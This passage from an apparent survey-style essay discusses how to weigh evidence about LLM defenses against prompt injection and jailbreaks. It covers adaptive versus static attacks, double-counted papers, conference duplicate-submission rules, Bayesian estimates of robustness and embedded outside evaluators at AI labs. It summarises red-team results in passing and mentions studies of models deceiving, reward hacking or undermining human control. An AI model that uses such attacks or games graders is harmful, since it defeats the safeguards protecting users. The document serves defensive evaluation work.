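Dependence among the re-tests matters less when they are used to refute a claim that a defense is robust. Such a claim covers every attack within stated limits, so one successful attack within those limits refutes it, no matter who found the attack or how many papers report that other attacks failed. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the same asymmetry, in which an attacker needs one technique that works while a defender has to stop many.

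A break is valid, however, only if the testers attack the defense as designed and give the attacker no more access than the claim allows. Zhan and colleagues' attacks, for example, don't refute a claim about attackers who cannot see inside the model. The attack must also actually succeed. An automated attacker can earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. A second team's test can also help catch mistakes.

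A long run of failed attacks is weak evidence that a defense is secure. In the evaluation by Deep and colleagues, a sandwiching defense went 276 rounds, or 2,760 attempts, without a near-complete leak. If those attempts had been independent, we could be 95% confident that the chance of such a leak was below about 0.11% per attempt. But the attacker caused one in the next round. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so past attempts are a poor guide to whether the next will succeed.

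A claim about average protection concerns how many attacks a defense would stop in ordinary use, so one successful attack can't settle it. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents. In one scenario on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of entries succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. Some entries still succeeded, so MELON was not robust, but it stopped most of those that would otherwise have worked. In the same scenario on a version of GPT-5, the success rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it.

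Tests with one scenario and one group of contestants cannot show which result is typical. To find out, teams using different benchmarks would need to test defenses on many models and tasks, against attackers like those the defenses will face. The existing re-tests are therefore strong evidence that particular defenses can fail, but they tell us little about how much protection defenses give on average.

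## How should reviewers and labs weigh these papers?

Survey authors can avoid much double counting by counting studies instead of papers. Medicine already has a rule for this that needs only small changes to work for LLM defenses.

### Adapting the Cochrane rule

*Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the *Cochrane Handbook*, requires reviewers to bring together all the reports of a study and treat the study as the unit of interest. Reviewers should keep the extra reports, which may contain useful details about how the researchers ran the study. But reviewers must choose which report to use for the results and justify the choice.

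Finding the reports that belong together can take what Li and colleagues call "detective work", as the team that studied ondansetron found. Most of the clues they recommend have a rough equivalent in papers on LLM defenses:

| Clue in a medical trial | Equivalent in a paper on a defense |
|---|---|
| Registration number | Link to the code or to an earlier preprint |
| Authors' names | Authors' names |
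| Sponsor and grant number | Funding statement |
| Dose and frequency of the treatment | Settings of the defense |
| Number of participants and their condition at the start | Number of test cases and attack success rate without the defense |
| Dates and length of follow-up | Model version and date of the test |

Every clue in the right-hand column is less precise than a registration number. A team may keep several studies in one code repository, and two teams may report the same number of test cases because they downloaded the same benchmark. Li and colleagues advise reviewers to use as many clues as possible and to write to the authors if doubts remain.

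One report can also describe more than one study. A defense paper may test the same method on three models and two benchmarks. A survey author should usually keep these results together, because the same people built the defense, chose its settings and ran the tests.

### A counting procedure for surveys

A survey author could go through the papers on a defense in five steps:

1. Link the reports of each study, and choose one as the source of its results.
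2. Record each study's team, attacks, model version and grader.
3. Group studies if one flaw could plausibly affect all of them.
4. Rate how hard each test was for the defense.
5. Count the groups, keeping static and adaptive tests apart.

In this invented example, a survey author has found seven papers on one kind of filter against prompt injection. The last column shows by how many percentage points the filter lowered the attack success rate.

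| Paper | Team | Attacks | Model | Grader | Test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preprint) | A | List X | Llama | Grader G | Static | 45 |
| 2 (conference version of 1) | A | List X | Llama | Grader G | Static | 45 |
| 3 (follow-up) | A | List X | Qwen | Grader G | Static | 42 |
| 4 | B | List X | Llama | Grader G | Static | 44 |
| 5 | C | List X | Qwen | Grader G | Static | 40 |
| 6 | D | Its own | Gemma | Its own | Static | 24 |
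| 7 | E | Its own | Llama | People | Adaptive | 6 |

All seven papers report a benefit, with an average drop of 35 points if each paper is counted separately. Papers 1 and 2 report the same study, so there are only six studies. Papers 1 to 5 all use list X and grader G, so they form one group, with an average drop of 43 points across its four studies. Papers 6 and 7 each form a group of their own.

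The author can then write that the filter stopped many known attacks in two groups of static tests but did little in the only adaptive test. The average over all three groups would be 24 points, but it would not be useful because it mixes resistance to known attacks with resistance to an attacker who adapts.

The number of groups depends on how much papers must overlap to be grouped together. There are six groups if only reports of the same study are combined, but two if any shared component is enough, because paper 7 also used Llama and so joins the first five. The author should report this range and explain the choice of three. The looser rule would be a poor default, since most teams test the same few models and it could put nearly the whole literature into one group. Shared attacks and graders are a better basis for grouping because they directly determine what a paper counts as a success.

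Grouping also hides some useful information. Papers 3 to 5 show that the first result did not depend on one model or one team's code, even though they can't show that the filter stops attacks missing from list X. A survey should therefore report both the number of studies and the number of groups. If its table also listed each paper's group, readers could check the count or group the papers differently.

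To rate a test, the author could check whether the attacker knew the defense, how many attempts the attacker had, and how often the attacks worked without the defense. A test deserves the lowest rating if the attacks fail even without the defense, as static attacks did against GPT-5 Mini in tests by Nasr and colleagues. An adaptive attack also deserves a low rating if it succeeds less often than a static one. The author should set these criteria before looking at the results. Otherwise, an author who likes a defense may decide that every test it failed was unfair.

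### What the conferences now require

Peer reviewers normally ask what a submission adds to earlier work. If a team submits two similar papers at the same time, each can look new because the other is still unpublished. NeurIPS (2026) and ICML therefore treat an author's concurrent submissions as prior work. Reviewers assess each paper as if the other were already published, and the conference may reject both if each would add too little to the other.

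The NeurIPS rule covers papers at any conference or journal that formally publishes them, and applies until review ends. ICML's version covers papers submitted to the same conference. A separate ICML rule bans papers that substantially repeat a published paper or one under review elsewhere.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also requires authors to cite and discuss any concurrent submission of theirs on a related topic, and to attach an anonymous copy. Under ICML's test, two papers should cite each other if someone who skimmed them side by side would wonder how they differ.

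*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) explains that ICML tightened its policy out of concern about authors who submit many small variations on one theme, a problem that generative AI has made worse. If authors break the citation rule, ICML may reject every paper by any of them, including papers by a group leader who didn't know about the violation.

AAAI's instructions for its 2027 conference contain the most detailed list of banned practices. Authors may not submit one paper twice with cosmetic changes, disguise a duplicate, or split a single contribution into several papers by method, data set or application. The organizers may judge papers with overlapping authors together, even if one of them is at another conference. Nobody may submit more than ten papers to the technical track.

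AAAI has also changed how it decides these cases. Wagstaff and colleagues found the three-person reviews at AAAI-26 so time-consuming that they recommended letting one trained organizer decide, with help from reliable software. The 2027 rules no longer specify how many people must review each case. AAAI can impose penalties ranging from rejection to bans of several years for serious violations, such as secretly submitting papers to get around the limit.

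These rules should reduce duplicate and fragmented publication, but two papers can comply with all of them and still share a flawed test.

### Links that anonymous review hides

The three conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which makes overlap harder to see. AAAI tells authors to refer to their earlier work in the third person, and ICML asks for the same wherever possible. A reviewer may therefore read that "Smith and colleagues" confirmed a defense's success without knowing that Smith also wrote the submission. AAAI also tells authors to avoid citing unpublished work that would identify them, though they can add those citations after acceptance.

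Conference rules stop reviewers from investigating overlap themselves. ICML tells them not to search the internet for the papers they review. NeurIPS tells them not to look for preprints, and not to mention a workshop version if they have seen one. NeurIPS also lets authors leave their own preprint of the submission uncited. These rules sensibly aim to keep reviewers from judging the authors' names instead of the work. As a result, only the organizers, who can see the names, can reliably check for overlap.

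Reviewers can still ask the authors for information that doesn't identify them. For a paper on an LLM defense, the most useful requests would be:

- which results also appear in another paper, including a preprint or workshop paper;
- which results for rival defenses the team measured itself, and which it copied;
- where the attacks came from, and whether the team also used them to train or adjust the defense;
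- the exact versions of the model and the grader, and how often the grader is wrong;
- how many attempts the attacker had, and who designed the attacks;
- every test the team ran, including those in which the defense did badly.

An area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, could handle any answer that would reveal the authors. Wagstaff and colleagues propose a more general safeguard, which would require authors to affirm when they submit that no similar version is under review elsewhere and that the paper cites any relevant concurrent AAAI submission by any of them.

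ICML requires authors to disclose financial interests, for example if a company paid for research that promotes its product. Program chairs can see these disclosures, but reviewers can't unless the chairs share some of the information. Reviewers may therefore not know that a filter's maker funded the test of that filter. Both ICML and NeurIPS require a statement about funding and conflicts of interest in the final version, so survey authors will usually know more about these interests than the original reviewers did.

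ICML plans to publish the original supplementary material of accepted papers, including the anonymous copies of concurrent submissions, unless the authors obtain an exception. This could help later readers, such as survey authors, find overlapping papers that the final version no longer mentions.

### What strict penalties could cost

Strict rules could discourage some useful papers. Suppose a team finds that its published defense fails on a new model. The result would warn anyone using the defense, but reviewers may consider it too small an addition to the first paper. AAAI advises authors to combine closely related ideas into one stronger submission, but following that advice could delay the warning by months. The team could avoid the delay by posting a preprint, which all three conferences allow, but it would get less credit than for a conference paper.

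The rules on overlapping authors don't apply to replications by other teams, but reviewers can still reject them for lack of novelty. NeurIPS has a category for negative results that could suit a failed replication, but it warns authors to expect a high bar.

Penalties that extend to an author's other papers could have a larger effect. If a conference wrongly penalized 1% of papers, and its mistakes were independent, the leader of a group with ten submissions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful penalty. At ICML, one such mistake could lead to the rejection of all ten papers. Some leaders would check their papers more carefully, which is the purpose of the rule. Others might tell students not to submit small follow-ups, even ones that disclose their connection to earlier work.

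Wagstaff and colleagues want conferences to agree on a range of penalties, because some cases are more serious than others. Penalties should be more severe for concealment than for overlap. If a team cites its earlier paper and explains what it reused, the harshest penalty should be rejection of the new paper. Otherwise, honest authors would risk further penalties by disclosing the overlap.

NeurIPS already tells reviewers they should generally reward authors for being open about a paper's limitations. Reviewers could also reward a clear account of overlap, even if they decide that the paper adds too little for the main conference.

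### How a lab might choose a defense

A lab can use the same principles to decide whether to trust a defense, as in this invented example. Before looking at any tests, the lab puts the odds at 1 to 4, a 20% probability, that the defense would withstand a determined attacker. It then finds nine papers reporting favorable static tests.

Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor:

factor = chance of this result if the defense is robust / chance of this result if it is not

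Suppose a robust defense would pass a static test 90% of the time and a breakable one 60%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the defense is robust by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An adaptive test is harder to pass. If a robust defense would pass it 80% of the time and a breakable one 10%, a pass multiplies the odds by 8.

| Evidence | Total factor | Probability the defense is robust, starting from 20% | Starting from 5% |
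|---|---|---|---|
| Nine static tests, counted as independent | 38.4 | 91% | 67% |
| Nine static tests, counted as one | 1.5 | 27% | 7% |
| One independent adaptive test | 8 | 67% | 30% |
| One static and one adaptive test | 12 | 75% | 39% |

The lab could be 91% confident if it treats the nine papers as nine tests, but only 27% confident if it treats them as one. If they do amount to one test, a single adaptive test would be more informative than all nine papers.

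Nine papers that repeat one result count as one test. If the nine tests overlap only in part, they count as more than one but fewer than nine. A rough method is to multiply the odds by 1.5 raised to the power of the effective number of studies. With a correlation of 0.1 between the tests, nine count as five, and the probability is about 65%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.8, and the probability is about 34%.

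Even this may be too optimistic, because static tests can't detect defenses that stop every known attack and fail only when an attacker adapts. Suppose 60% of breakable defenses are like this. They would pass any number of static tests, even from nine teams with different data, models and graders. If robust defenses always passed too, the total factor could never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and the probability could never rise above 29%.

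**The factor for an adaptive test** depends on how hard the attacker tried. If a half-hearted attacker breaks only half of the breakable defenses, the factor falls from 8 to 1.6 and the probability falls from 67% to 29%. The lab should ask about the attacker's methods and number of attempts before giving much weight to the word "adaptive".

Selective reporting also reduces the factor. Suppose a team runs three independent static tests and publishes only a favorable one. The team will get at least one favorable result 99.9% of the time if the defense is robust and 93.6% of the time if it is breakable. The factor is then about 1.07, so the published result is almost no evidence about whether the defense is robust. Reviewers should therefore ask for the results of every test the team ran.

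The starting probability matters too, and the re-tests by Nasr and colleagues can't establish it because the team didn't choose which defenses to test at random. If the lab starts from 5% instead of 20%, a good adaptive test raises the probability only to 30%.

With the same assumptions, a failed adaptive test multiplies the odds that the defense is robust by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and lowers the probability from 20% to 5%. Some doubt remains because the test may be flawed. If the lab confirms that the break is valid, it should conclude that the defense isn't robust.

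The lab may still want a defense that isn't robust, because it could stop many ordinary attacks. The right choice depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. A 67% chance that a defense is robust may be enough for an agent that summarizes public web pages. For an agent that can send money, a one-in-three chance that the defense isn't robust is a good reason to limit what the agent can do, whatever the test results.

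### What labs publish about their own models

Labs publish some test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. A lab can test the exact model and filters that its customers will use, which outside researchers often can't do. But it also chooses the attacks, the grader, the number of attempts and which results to publish.

The counting procedure works for these documents too. If a lab runs the same prompt injection test on five successive models, the five results belong to one group. A falling attack success rate could mean that the models have become more robust, or that the lab's training has made them better at that particular test. Testing the models on an attack the lab has never used before would help tell these explanations apart.

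Figures from different labs are hard to compare unless the tests match. Kurakin and colleagues' results are easier to compare because they tested models from several developers in the same study. But a result for a model with its outside defenses switched off, like theirs for Gemini 4 Argon, doesn't show how well the complete product would resist an attack.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*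 that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

The first major test of this arrangement concerned the pace of AI research, not defenses. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Readers would have to judge a similar report on a defense partly by METR's reputation.

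Anthropic's separate arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more relevant to LLM defenses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the work will include testing the models' safeguards and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

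Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it receives model access and free usage from AI companies. That could also create some pressure, since a company might withdraw access after a critical report.

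OpenAI announced its own program in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

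At least two of the four projects concern other risks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or human control. Under the agreement, Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding unintended ways to score well). Neither plan lists jailbreaks or prompt injection.

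OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives examples of outside tests of GPT-5, including tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking skills. These tests measure what a model can or might do, so a good result doesn't show that a defense would stop an attacker.

### Do these evaluators provide independent evidence on defenses?

The announced projects provide little such evidence so far. Accenture's planned tests of safeguards come closest, and OpenAI's program also covers safeguards in general. But planned tests have no results yet, and "safeguards" can include many things besides defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

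An evaluator can be financially independent of a lab without producing independent evidence. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and having no equity in the company they evaluate. These help protect an evaluator's judgment, but an unpaid team that reruns a lab's own attacks with the lab's grader will repeat any errors in them. A paid contractor who designs new attacks and checks the replies by hand could provide more independent evidence, though readers would have more reason to worry about which results the contractor chose to report.

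METR's work at both companies could create another kind of overlap. If METR used the same attacks on both companies' models, the results might be excellent for comparing the models, but they would not be two fully independent tests of a type of defense that both companies use.

Access may still make a large difference, because an evaluator who can see a filter's settings and the model's internal workings can build a stronger adaptive attack than most outsiders. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that many questions remain about both the science and the independence of outside evaluation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

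The most useful project for a lab choosing a defense would be a serious adaptive test, run by people who did not build the defense and using attacks its developers had not seen. The evaluators should agree in advance to publish the result whether or not the defense holds, along with the model version, the number of attempts and any limits on their access. They could withhold the working attacks for safety and let a second evaluator check them privately.
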